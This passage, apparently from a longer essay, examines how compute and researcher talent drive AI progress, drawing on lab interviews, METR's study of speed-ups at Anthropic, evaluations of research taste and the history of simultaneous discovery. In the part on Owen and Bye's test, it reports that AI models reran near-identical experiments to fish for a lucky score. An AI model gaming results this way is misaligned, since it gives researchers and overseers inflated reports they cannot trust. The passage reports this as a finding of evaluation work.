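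The cleanest test of how researchers and compute combine would be to give teams inside a lab randomly chosen amounts of each. This would be expensive, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests giving the teams AI labour instead of people. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### What researchers inside the labs expect

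*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies of each employee joined the company, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would provide 900 times as much labour. The company would have enough extra chips to run the copies, but its compute for training and experiments would grow only at the usual rate.

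Most of the five said the main constraint was the time that experiments take to run. One said that researchers already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Overall, they thought AI progress might become between 2 and 20 times as fast, but they were very uncertain. One expected three years of progress to take two years, a speed-up of only 1.5 times, while another expected 60 years of progress to take three.

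With the weights of 0.7 and 0.3, multiplying labour by 900 on fixed compute would raise research input about 130-fold at an elasticity of 2.58, 7.7-fold at an elasticity of one, and not at all at zero. The researchers' guesses are mostly closest to the middle case. But duplicated work would also reduce the speed-up. If λ were 0.5, the 130-fold increase in research input would make progress only about 11 times as fast, which is within their range. They were guessing about AI progress as a whole, which depends partly on training compute, so they must have expected a larger speed-up for algorithms alone. The interviews are therefore evidence against an elasticity of zero, but we can't tell from them how much of the limit comes from poor substitution and how much from duplicated work.

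The researchers, who had seen the work first-hand, disagreed most about the value of research judgement, or how much a lab could gain by choosing and running its experiments better. One put the gain from allocating people and chips better at 5% for a whole project, while another put it at 10 to 100 times. A sceptic argued that competent people already choose experiments well, and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another researcher suggested that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so a better selection would include more of the valuable ones.

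They also described work in which people are scarcer than chips. A small experiment mainly requires coding time. One researcher said that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular use, takes little compute and is limited more by a lack of talent. But reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improved GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so tests on small models could have led a lab to drop it.

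Five people from the interviewers' own networks are a very small sample. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

### When extra workers find the same ideas

The standard production function treats labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The function implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and other recent papers model research in ways that avoid this implication.

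Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. Both work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. People can reach the whole tree, while an AI agent can reach only up to a certain height. If h is the share of apples within the agent's reach, the share still on the tree is

h × e^(−a − b) + (1 − h) × e^(−a)

where a is human effort multiplied by the rate at which people find apples, and b is the same for the agent. The agent's effort appears only in the first term, so no amount of it can remove the apples higher up.

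Suppose half the apples are within the agent's reach and one run finds 80% of those. The first run picks 40% of the whole tree, the second 8% and the third 1.6%. Ten agents would pick barely more than three. Cunningham and Shetty write that one agent can be as good as one human, "but two agents are not as good as two humans".

Cunningham and Shetty draw on evidence from the spring of 2026. In a public contest to train a model to the level of GPT-2 as fast as possible, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. People contributed Muon, a new optimiser that cut the time by 21% and that several developers have since used to train much larger models. Two of the contributions from AI systems were standard programming improvements worth about 1% each. In a similar project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes in two days, kept about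 20 and made training 11% faster. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that the improvements agents could find at that time were worth between a week and a month of professional work. They expect that value to rise with each new generation of models.

In their model, human effort has no such limit. Each additional month of it removes the same proportion of the remaining apples, however many people have already searched. This assumption favors large teams. Ten researchers who have read the same papers and learned at the same labs may well propose the same changes, and the limit on agents would then apply to them too. Cunningham and Shetty don't extend their model this way, and nobody has measured how much researchers' ideas overlap. Where they do overlap, a researcher adds less to a team than they could find alone.

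Tadepalli reaches a similar limit by dividing research into tasks, some of which AI can't do. The tasks complement each other, with a baseline elasticity of 0.61 between them and a range of 0 to 0.83. This elasticity differs from the one between people and chips, and the model leaves out shortages of experiment compute. If AI could do half the tasks and its labour were unlimited, research capacity would rise to at most 5.9 times what the human staff could do alone. At an elasticity of zero, it would only double, because people would spend all their time on the other half. The same ceiling would apply if the AI were replaced by junior staff who could do only half the tasks.

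Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, similarly makes the gain in any research field depend on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that data can also be a bottleneck. It gives the example of a model that needs two processes, where total compute is the sum of what each uses. If researchers make only one process more efficient, the other soon accounts for nearly all the compute, and further work on the first barely matters. The value of a hire therefore depends on whether that person can work on the lab's bottleneck.

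### Faster progress at Anthropic

By late 2026, a smaller version of the hypothetical machine workforce that the interviewers had asked about existed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a partial test of what much more labour can do when compute is limited.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study of progress at Anthropic by a small METR team. The team studied benchmark results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.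 It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the following year.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

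The production function's prediction for such a case depends on the elasticity. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers very likely an overestimate. With the same experiment compute, the earlier weights and no waste from parallel work, four times the labour would make progress 1.7 times as fast at an elasticity of 2.58, 1.5 times as fast at one, and no faster at zero. METR's estimate fits the first two better and, taken at face value, rules out zero, where extra labour is useless without extra chips.

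But Anthropic's experiment compute did not stay the same. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli replied that research compute could still explain much of the speed-up, since a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. He uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, which is the production function with an elasticity of one. If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI labour accounts for less than half of the acceleration. For instance, splitting METR's 80% in those proportions would attribute 44% to AI labour. Even an elasticity of zero could fit the data if frontier-size experiments had doubled as well.

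The most useful evidence for settling this is not public. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because it did not want to help other developers. According to Mowshowitz, this included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR was allowed to say that its findings depended on the redacted material, and it added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Readers are therefore better able to check the claim that progress sped up than the claim that nothing prevents it from speeding up further.

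In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Those chips could have run experiments instead, so OpenAI presumably believes that the extra labour from coding agents is worth more than the experiments it gives up, at least at first. However, the starting share may have been tiny.

### One more researcher or a better one

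In a lab with 1,000 equally good researchers and the weights used above, adding one more of the same quality increases labour by 0.1% and research input by about 0.03%. That is an upper estimate, because it assumes that the new person's work doesn't overlap with anyone else's. If a shortage of chips leaves no room for more experiments, the gain is close to zero.

A researcher with better judgement can also help a lab avoid a few wasted runs, which has the same effect as giving it more compute for experiments. Making all of the research compute 1% more effective raises research input by about 0.7%. The lab would need to hire about 23 more ordinary researchers to get the same gain.

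The elasticity barely changes that comparison when the improvement is small, but it matters a great deal when the improvement is large. Suppose one team's choices doubled what the lab learned from its chips. To match this, the lab would need about 2,700 more ordinary researchers at an elasticity of 2.58, and about 4,000 more at an elasticity of one. At 0.5, no number would be enough, because even an unlimited staff would raise research input only by a factor of 1.43, while the better choices would raise it by a factor of 1.54. The harder it is to replace chips with people, the more a lab should prefer a few researchers who use the chips well to many who need chips of their own.

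Cheap machine labour strengthens this preference for a few exceptional people. When agents can write the code and try the obvious changes, another person who does the same work adds little. Tadepalli's model implies that human effort on the tasks agents can't yet do becomes more valuable as agents take over the rest. If a later AI model matches people at research judgement as well, the preference would weaken.

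These figures assume that one person can make a whole lab's compute 1% more effective, but the formula can't show whether anyone does. A gain of 0.01% would be worth less than a quarter as much as an ordinary hire.

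## How much researchers differ in ability

Whether one person can make a whole lab's compute 1% more effective depends on how research judgement works and how much researchers differ in it. No good direct measure exists for frontier lab staff. The limited evidence comes from other sciences, companies with few chips, and tests that compare researchers with AI models.

### What research judgement involves

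A lab has more ideas than it can test. Suppose its staff have 200 proposals for the next model and enough chips for ten large experiments. Small tests narrow the list, but their results don't always carry over to large networks. A researcher who can predict a result can skip the experiment and save the chips for cases where the answer is uncertain.

*TastyBench*, a 2025 attempt to measure research taste, separates strategic taste (choosing problems) from tactical taste (designing experiments and interpreting their results). Tactical taste shows in small decisions, such as whether to test one change at a time. If a lab changes both its data and its optimiser and the score rises, it doesn't know which change to keep.

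Training results are often ambiguous, because two runs that differ only in their random starting weights end with slightly different scores. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave human experts and AI models the same research tasks and compared how they worked. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also packed several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually made one change at a time.

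The riskiest decision is to attempt a yolo run. Suppose one contains ten untested changes and any bad one spoils it. A researcher who is right about each change 90% of the time gets a good run 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). One who is right 97% of the time gets a good run 74% of the time, about twice as often. In practice a lab can often find and remove the faulty change, which shrinks the difference, but at frontier scale even one restart is expensive.

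Judgement also makes the difference in Anson Ho's example at Epoch AI of a lab with ten experiment slots. An exceptional researcher would learn from three of the ten experiments, while very good researchers would learn from two, no matter how many such researchers the lab hired.

The example depends as much on the assumption that the very good researchers all get the same two insights as on the exceptional researcher's talent. If a second very good researcher shared only one insight with the first, the pair would have three between them and match the exceptional one. If each had an independent 20% chance of learning something from each experiment, two of them would together get 3.6 insights on average, more than the exceptional researcher's three.

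### The spread in scientific output

Studies of scientists in other fields have found very large differences in output. Alfred Lotka counted publications in chemistry and physics in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926). The number of authors with n papers was roughly 1/n² of the number with one, so for every 10,000 people who published one paper, about 100 published ten and one published a hundred. Around 60% of all authors published only one.

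Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis extended this to other kinds of work in *The Best and the Rest* (2012). They tested whether a normal (bell-shaped) curve or a power law better fitted each of 198 samples, which together covered more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. A power law, which is a curve like Lotka's with a long tail of extreme performers, fitted better in 94% of the samples. Under a power law, every large field has some people who produce ten times the average, whereas there would be almost none under a normal curve.

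Researchers can differ greatly in output without differing greatly in any one skill. The physicist William Shockley, who studied publication rates in research laboratories in 1957, suggested that producing a paper depends on about eight abilities, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop. If the abilities multiply, someone who is 50% better at each produces about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). Epoch AI raises the possibility that skills multiply in AI research too, where they might include coordinating chips in a cluster, research engineering and inventing algorithms.

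Critics doubt that counts of output measure ability. James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett argued in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that the choice of measure produces much of the skew. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted academics' papers in leading journals. Most academics publish none or one, and nobody can publish fewer than zero, so the counts would be skewed even if ability followed a bell curve.

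Accumulated advantage can also produce a heavy tail. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon showed that a curve very close to Lotka's appears, even without differences in talent, if an author's chance of writing the next paper is proportional to the number that author has already written. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt found a real case among young Dutch scientists in *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018). Applicants who scored just above the funding line for a grant collected more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as those just below it, although the two groups' scores were almost identical.

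Conditions in AI labs favor this effect, because researchers need chips to show results and managers give chips to people who have shown results. Two years after a first large experiment that happened to work, a researcher may have ten times a colleague's experiment budget and a much better track record.

Following people through whole careers can partly separate luck from ability. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues did this for physicists in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016). A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, which suggests that chance plays a large part in which project succeeds. But a model with luck alone didn't fit the records, so they multiplied luck by a personal factor that differed between scientists and stayed about the same throughout each career. Some of the difference between people therefore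 lasts, although the factor may include lasting advantages, such as a good institution, as well as ability.

### Strong and weak members of a team

Frontier models come from teams, and a spread in individual ability may matter less there than it does for people working alone. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones examined 24 million research articles and 3.9 million American patents in *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (2019). They gave each person an index based on citations and then checked which combination of the members' indices best predicted how often others cited the team's work. The best predictor was close to the harmonic mean:

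team impact ∝ n / (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/aₙ)

Here n is the number of members and each a is one member's index. A harmonic mean stays close to the smallest values it averages. For a pair with indices of 10 and 1, it is 1.8, while the ordinary average is 5.5. Replacing the stronger member with someone whose index is 20 raises it only to 1.9, while replacing the weaker one with someone whose index is 2 raises it to 3.3. Teams did better than people working alone, but the advantage shrank as the gap between members grew.

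This result and the ten-slot example, where the best judge determines the outcome, could both be true of the same lab, though they look like opposites. One engineer's undetected bug can spoil a training run on thousands of chips, so the weakest member matters a lot in carrying out the work. But a lab can let its best judge choose which run to do and ignore the others. Ahmadpoor and Jones studied papers and patents, where co-authors usually share the execution, so their result applies better to a research team than to the person who allocates its chips. It still gives a lab a reason to surround an exceptional researcher with other strong people.

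### Estimates for AI researchers

Estimates for AI researchers are only guesses. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has a model of how fast AI could automate its own research. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, put the gap between a company's best and median researchers at about threefold. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) acknowledges that data support only some of the model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

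The model also assumes that each standard deviation of skill multiplies the value of an experiment by the same factor, which is consistent with answers from a survey of 12 people. On a bell curve, the 99.9th percentile is about three standard deviations above the median, so the factor for each standard deviation is about 1.55. A researcher two standard deviations above the median, better than roughly 98% of the others, gets 2.4 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher.

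These numbers make the 1% in question look attainable. If a researcher controls 1% of a lab's experiment compute and gets 3.7 times as much from it as a median colleague would, the lab's experiment compute becomes 2.7% more effective. With the researcher at two standard deviations instead, the improvement would be 1.4%, so the better one adds about 1.3 points. A lead who decided how to use a tenth of the chips would add ten times as much. But the calculation depends on the 3.7, and the five researchers Forethought interviewed in 2024 disagreed by far more than that about the gains from better choices.

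The ratio is hard to measure because work at frontier labs is secret and collective, and because the results of researchers who choose different problems can't be compared directly. Standard tests avoid these problems by using small, separate tasks. Epoch AI objects that real projects have millions of lines of code, unclear measures of success and many people to coordinate.

Experienced researchers also disagree about which research ideas are good. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had AI safety researchers score model-written research proposals, discuss their disagreements and then revise the scores. The analysis included only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers had reported strong confidence. Even on those pairs, the estimated chance that another experienced researcher would agree with the preferred choice was 77%, compared with 50% by chance. If experts disagree this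 often about the easier cases, employers must also find it hard to tell in advance which researchers choose well. The 77% measures agreement rather than accuracy, since nobody ran the proposed experiments to see which were better.

### Labs with little compute

If rare judgement could replace chips, labs with good researchers and few chips should sometimes take the lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether they can. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

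DeepSeek, another Chinese company, offers the best evidence that talent matters. Its researchers developed multi-head latent attention, which lets a model store a compressed record of the text it has already processed, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that grades several answers to the same question against one another. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of their figure for OpenAI's earlier o1. But the o1 figure is speculative, and R1's developers already knew from o1 that the approach worked. DeepSeek is also not unusual by one measure, the regression by Mertens and colleagues, where its efficiency factor of 2.3 was far below the highest.

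A shortage of chips may even help with invention, because it gives a lab good reason to try risky methods that save chips, while a company planning a run many times larger loses many times more if a risky method fails. But better methods spread. DeepSeek, for example, published its methods and its models' weights, so richer companies could adopt whatever was useful. If a new technique triples efficiency for both a lab with ten units of compute and a rival with one, their effective compute rises to 30 units and three, and the gap remains tenfold. To close it, the poorer lab needs methods that its rivals don't copy, or methods that help small runs more than large ones, whereas the Transformer helped large runs more.

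The scale that Ho and colleagues built can roughly convert such a gap into time. Having a tenth of the training compute lowers capability by 0.39 units (0.168 × ln 10), or about eight months of progress at the frontier's yearly gain of 0.55 units. With the separate estimates from different Llama generations, the figure could be anywhere from five to eleven months. A lab that kept a threefold efficiency advantage entirely to itself would recover about four of the eight months. So exceptional researchers can make a visible difference, but they would need a lasting tenfold efficiency advantage to close the gap.

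Poorer labs can also use distillation, which means training on the outputs of stronger models, to help them catch up, and this takes little judgement. Epoch AI thinks it may reduce the compute they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and finds it the most convincing explanation of how such labs might keep up. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling Claude. A small lab's good results may therefore depend partly on a large lab's compute, so they are an unreliable measure of the small lab's researchers.

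Chips and talent go to the same labs, so we can't tell how much either matters from which labs succeed. OpenAI and Google produced the modern large language models, the research on how performance scales with compute, and the first reasoning models, but they also had the money to hire the people they wanted. The lack of wins by small labs therefore doesn't show that talent matters little.

Companies with plenty of chips are a more informative case. Epoch AI's researchers think xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Mertens and colleagues likewise found large differences in efficiency between models from the same company. Compute may set the range in which a lab can compete, but its staff can evidently waste much of that compute.

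### Comparing people with AI models

Tests of AI models provide the most controlled evidence about research judgement, because dozens of attempts can start from the same problem with the same budget. In *TasteVal*, the person or model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while the same separate coding agent does the programming for everyone. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks, such as selecting pretraining data or fine-tuning a model. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours.

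Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to read up on the subject first. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The study defines skill as compute efficiency, so someone who needs 20 hours of chip time to match a score that took the best expert 40 hours has twice the expert's skill. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on this measure, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

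On problems with a clear score and quick feedback, machines now design experiments better than good specialists, so researchers whose advantage lies in that kind of work are becoming less scarce. The evidence is weaker for work without a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the efficiency of two models roughly halved, but with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts never attempted that version, so their efficiency might have fallen too.

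None of the tasks involved choosing a problem. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted the final submissions by originality and found that all 540 from models used only components already in the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined published parts, 20% followed a known recipe and 8% changed the structure of a known part. Forty hours on one chip probably gives nobody much chance to invent. If exceptional researchers differ from good ones mainly in their ideas, this test wouldn't measure most of the difference.

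In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI directly tested whether AI models could invent a training technique. They chose a recent one called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They then asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper to develop their own technique to beat a strong existing baseline. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

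OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain at similar training times, or 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed training. Sol also seems to have copied older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 reported a gain, but its technique did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5's working notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The experts in *TasteVal* who measured the noise first did so to avoid being misled by chance, whereas the models exploited it knowingly.

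Two newer models had probably read about SDPO in training, but this didn't fully solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of the method. Fable 5.1 began to implement it, got several negative results and dropped it. That was a failure of judgement, because the idea was right and the model misread its early experiments. A human team may have persisted through similar results to get SDPO working, or may have implemented it correctly the first time.

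Owen and Bye chose a human success for the comparison, so the gap between 15% and 100% does not measure how much better people are than models. Researchers publish the techniques that work, and many teams given 3,000 hours of chip time would also have produced nothing. A fair comparison would give the same problem and budget to human researchers picked in advance. It would also show how much those researchers differ in their ability to invent techniques, which no test of this size has yet measured.

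The models are also weak at proposing research. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from literature available in 2025, and *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared these with the papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched people fairly well on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, scoring proposals by their resemblance to later papers favors those that follow the field, so the most original proposal might have scored badly.

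## Whether others would have made the same discoveries

Even a researcher who is far more inventive than her colleagues adds little to progress if somebody else would have had the same idea a few weeks later. People who think progress follows compute believe this is usually the case. They argue that an idea becomes findable once the earlier ideas, tools, data and chips it needs exist, and that several capable groups will be looking by then. If both claims hold, losing one person delays a discovery but doesn't prevent it.

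The argument doesn't establish how long the delay would be. Suppose each of the other labs searching for an idea would take two years on average to find it, with the same chance of success at any moment. The expected delay is two years with one such lab, about five months with five, and about ten weeks with ten. But this assumes the labs search independently. If they all dismiss the idea for the same reason, ten may be no faster than one.

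### Simultaneous discovery

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone within hours of each other. Ogburn thought that existing knowledge explained most of this. For example, once people had boats and steam engines, he thought somebody was very likely to combine them. He was less sure about the wheel, which people seem to have invented only once, and he admitted that it must have required more than rolling logs and domesticated animals. This makes his explanation hard to test, because if nobody makes an invention, one can always say that some unknown input was missing.

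The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that appear to have a single author. One of his cases was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries stayed unknown after his death until other people made them again. This is better evidence than most of the 1922 list, because the later discoverers could not have got the ideas from Cavendish. Merton held that a discovery usually has one author only because its announcement stops others from making it. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, he supported this by citing how much scientists worry about priority. The worry shows that scientists think rivals are close behind them, though they could be wrong.

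More basically, a list of simultaneous discoveries leaves out every idea that only one person had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that tried to measure the rate. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics found that 63% had lost a race to publish at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% had already lost one on their current project. Assuming that they were halfway through on average, the risk for a whole project is about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database before publication, two teams had worked on the same thing in 2.9% of cases. American patent examiners dealt with 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, or 0.02% of about 6.3 million patents.

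If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does within 20 years is between 54% (0.97²⁰) and 67% (0.98²⁰). At that rate, most findings would not be replaced within any period a company would care about. Long separations between groups of scientists suggest something similar. World War I delayed journals from enemy countries by more than a year, and the topics of papers on the two sides became less similar. When the Cold War ended, the mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years and that nobody he asked in America could solve. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

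A model in the historian Derek de Solla Price's *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) helps to reconcile the lists with the low rates. A thousand blindfolded men each reach for one of a thousand apples. About 368 apples have no hand on them, 368 have one, and 264 have two or more. If we remove one man, there is a 37% chance that nobody else is holding his apple. More generally, the chance that no one else finds an idea is e^(−m), where m is the average number of other people who would find it. The chance is 5% if m is 3 and 97% if m is 0.03. People who disagree about whether researchers are replaceable mostly disagree about m, which is different for every idea.

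Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. This should raise m in AI, where everybody can see that halving the cost of training would be worth billions of dollars, and several labs are always looking for ways to do it. It should raise m much less for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, was more careful than the 1961 slogan suggests. He wrote that historians know who solved a problem but seldom how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many competent people it takes to make a discovery likely. If few people are looking, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable". He also argued that geniuses matter even if others would have rediscovered everything they found, because replacing them would have taken a considerable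 number of other scientists. If a researcher has ten good ideas in a year, and a different person would have had each one two months later, a lab would need ten people to replace her.

### When a field loses its star

Sudden deaths and dismissals are a more direct test, because they remove people for reasons unrelated to how the research was going.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. They compared the stars' coauthors with similar coauthors of eminent scientists who had not died. The stars' coauthors published 5% to 8% less, adjusted for quality, and the decline lasted. With 47 coauthors per star, the loss equals the output of roughly two to four average coauthors, in addition to the star's own lost work. The decline was steeper for coauthors who worked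 on closely related topics, but no steeper when the star had good connections at the National Institutes of Health, the main funder. The coauthors therefore seem to have lost a source of ideas rather than a patron.

That is a large effect for one person, but it doesn't cover people who never worked with the star. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied whole subfields. For each of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, they used a text-matching tool to find the articles closest in subject to the scientist's recent papers. They compared the resulting 3,076 small subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive, and left the stars' own articles out of the count.

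After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer articles in the subfield, while everybody else published 8.6% more. Within five years newcomers had fully made up for the collaborators' decline, and the subfield as a whole grew by about 5%, although that estimate is imprecise. The extra articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and they came mainly from people who had not been active in the subfield, not from the star's established rivals. Very few of the stars had controlled grants or journals, so outsiders had probably stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a leading figure.

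This is evidence that a field can produce as much good work without its star, but it is weaker evidence that somebody else makes the same discoveries. The field did well, but in a different direction. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main topics, but they drew on different and more recent literature and mostly didn't build on the star's papers.

Fabian Waldinger studied the scientists whom the Nazi government dismissed from German universities from 1933, about 15% of those in physics, chemistry and mathematics. *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found that the professors who stayed were no less productive after losing even very good colleagues in their own departments. An earlier version of the paper found that losing a coauthor of average quality did reduce a scientist's output, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compared the dismissals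 with wartime bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for decades, partly because weakened departments hired weaker replacements. Losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

The world lost less than those departments did. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found that American patenting rose by 31% in the émigré chemists' fields.

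Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with other structures, such as particle physics, where a few very large teams need expensive equipment. Frontier AI looks more like particle physics than biology. An outsider with a good idea can't enter without chips. But when a lead leaves a company, the chips they controlled go straight to somebody else there, who may have a different idea.

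### Three cases from AI

The Transformer is a good test of the first premise, because most of its parts already existed. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a translation network, which let it weigh the words of the original sentence as it produced each new word. The network was slow to train because it still read text one word at a time. In 2016 a Google team showed that a model using attention could judge whether one sentence follows from another without reading word by word. In May 2017 Facebook researchers published a translation network that could process a whole sentence in parallel using convolutions, a technique from image recognition. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the Transformer a month later. It scored 28.4 on a standard English–German translation test, against 25.2 for Facebook's single model, and its largest version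 trained for three and a half days on eight chips.

So several groups were looking, the inputs were available, and many university labs could have afforded the experiment. But Jakob Uszkoreit co-wrote the 2016 Google paper and was also on the Transformer team, so the closest precursor was not independent. Nobody else published the same design at about the same time, and once Google had published, nobody had any reason to. It seems a fair guess that the design would have come about a year later without the Google team, but anything from a few months to three years would fit the evidence.

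The Transformer's 77-fold advantage over LSTMs, which Gundlach and colleagues measured at 2017 scale, equals about three years of growth in compute at 4.1-fold a year. As a rough ceiling, then, if nobody had ever found the Transformer or anything like it, the field would have been about three years behind in 2017 and about four in 2023, when the estimated advantage was 352-fold. The ceiling would be higher if companies had invested less because older networks offered a lower return.

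For the decision to bet on scaling, the second premise is the weak one. The bet was to spend far more on a simple model, expecting it to keep improving with size. There was public evidence for this. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, showed that errors fell along smooth curves as data and models grew. Google had far more chips than OpenAI, but OpenAI built GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in 2020. That year, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that competitors could copy GPT-3 fairly easily and mainly lacked the belief that scaling would work.

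Other companies would probably have taken one to two years longer than OpenAI to build a model the size of GPT-3, and a cautious industry might have taken longer still. The largest language models of this type grew about elevenfold in a year, from OpenAI's 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to Microsoft's 17 billion. At that pace, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion around February 2021, nine months after OpenAI did. In fact, Huawei announced a 200-billion-parameter model in April 2021, and the Israeli company AI21 announced one of 178 billion that August. But nine months is closer to a minimum, because the trend started from OpenAI's own GPT-2, which Nvidia and others were openly scaling up, and the later companies had seen GPT-3 work.

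A comment on the forum post *Are AGI labs building up important intangibles?* notes that Anthropic built its infrastructure for training large models from scratch in less than a year, "with the benefit of experience". Its founders had come from OpenAI. People who know how to do something can repeat it quickly elsewhere, but that doesn't show how quickly a lab without them would have decided to try.

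The delay looks shortest for reasoning models. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released a preview of its own model about ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which scored 79.8% on a hard mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, presented a comparable model the same day, which looks like a textbook case of simultaneous discovery.

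They weren't independent of OpenAI, though. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning and didn't publish its training method, but it did announce that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked and kept improving with more compute. A lab that knows this can commit its chips without worrying that the idea is a dead end. The four months between o1 and R1 therefore show how long it took to catch up after a strong hint, and it would have taken longer without one.

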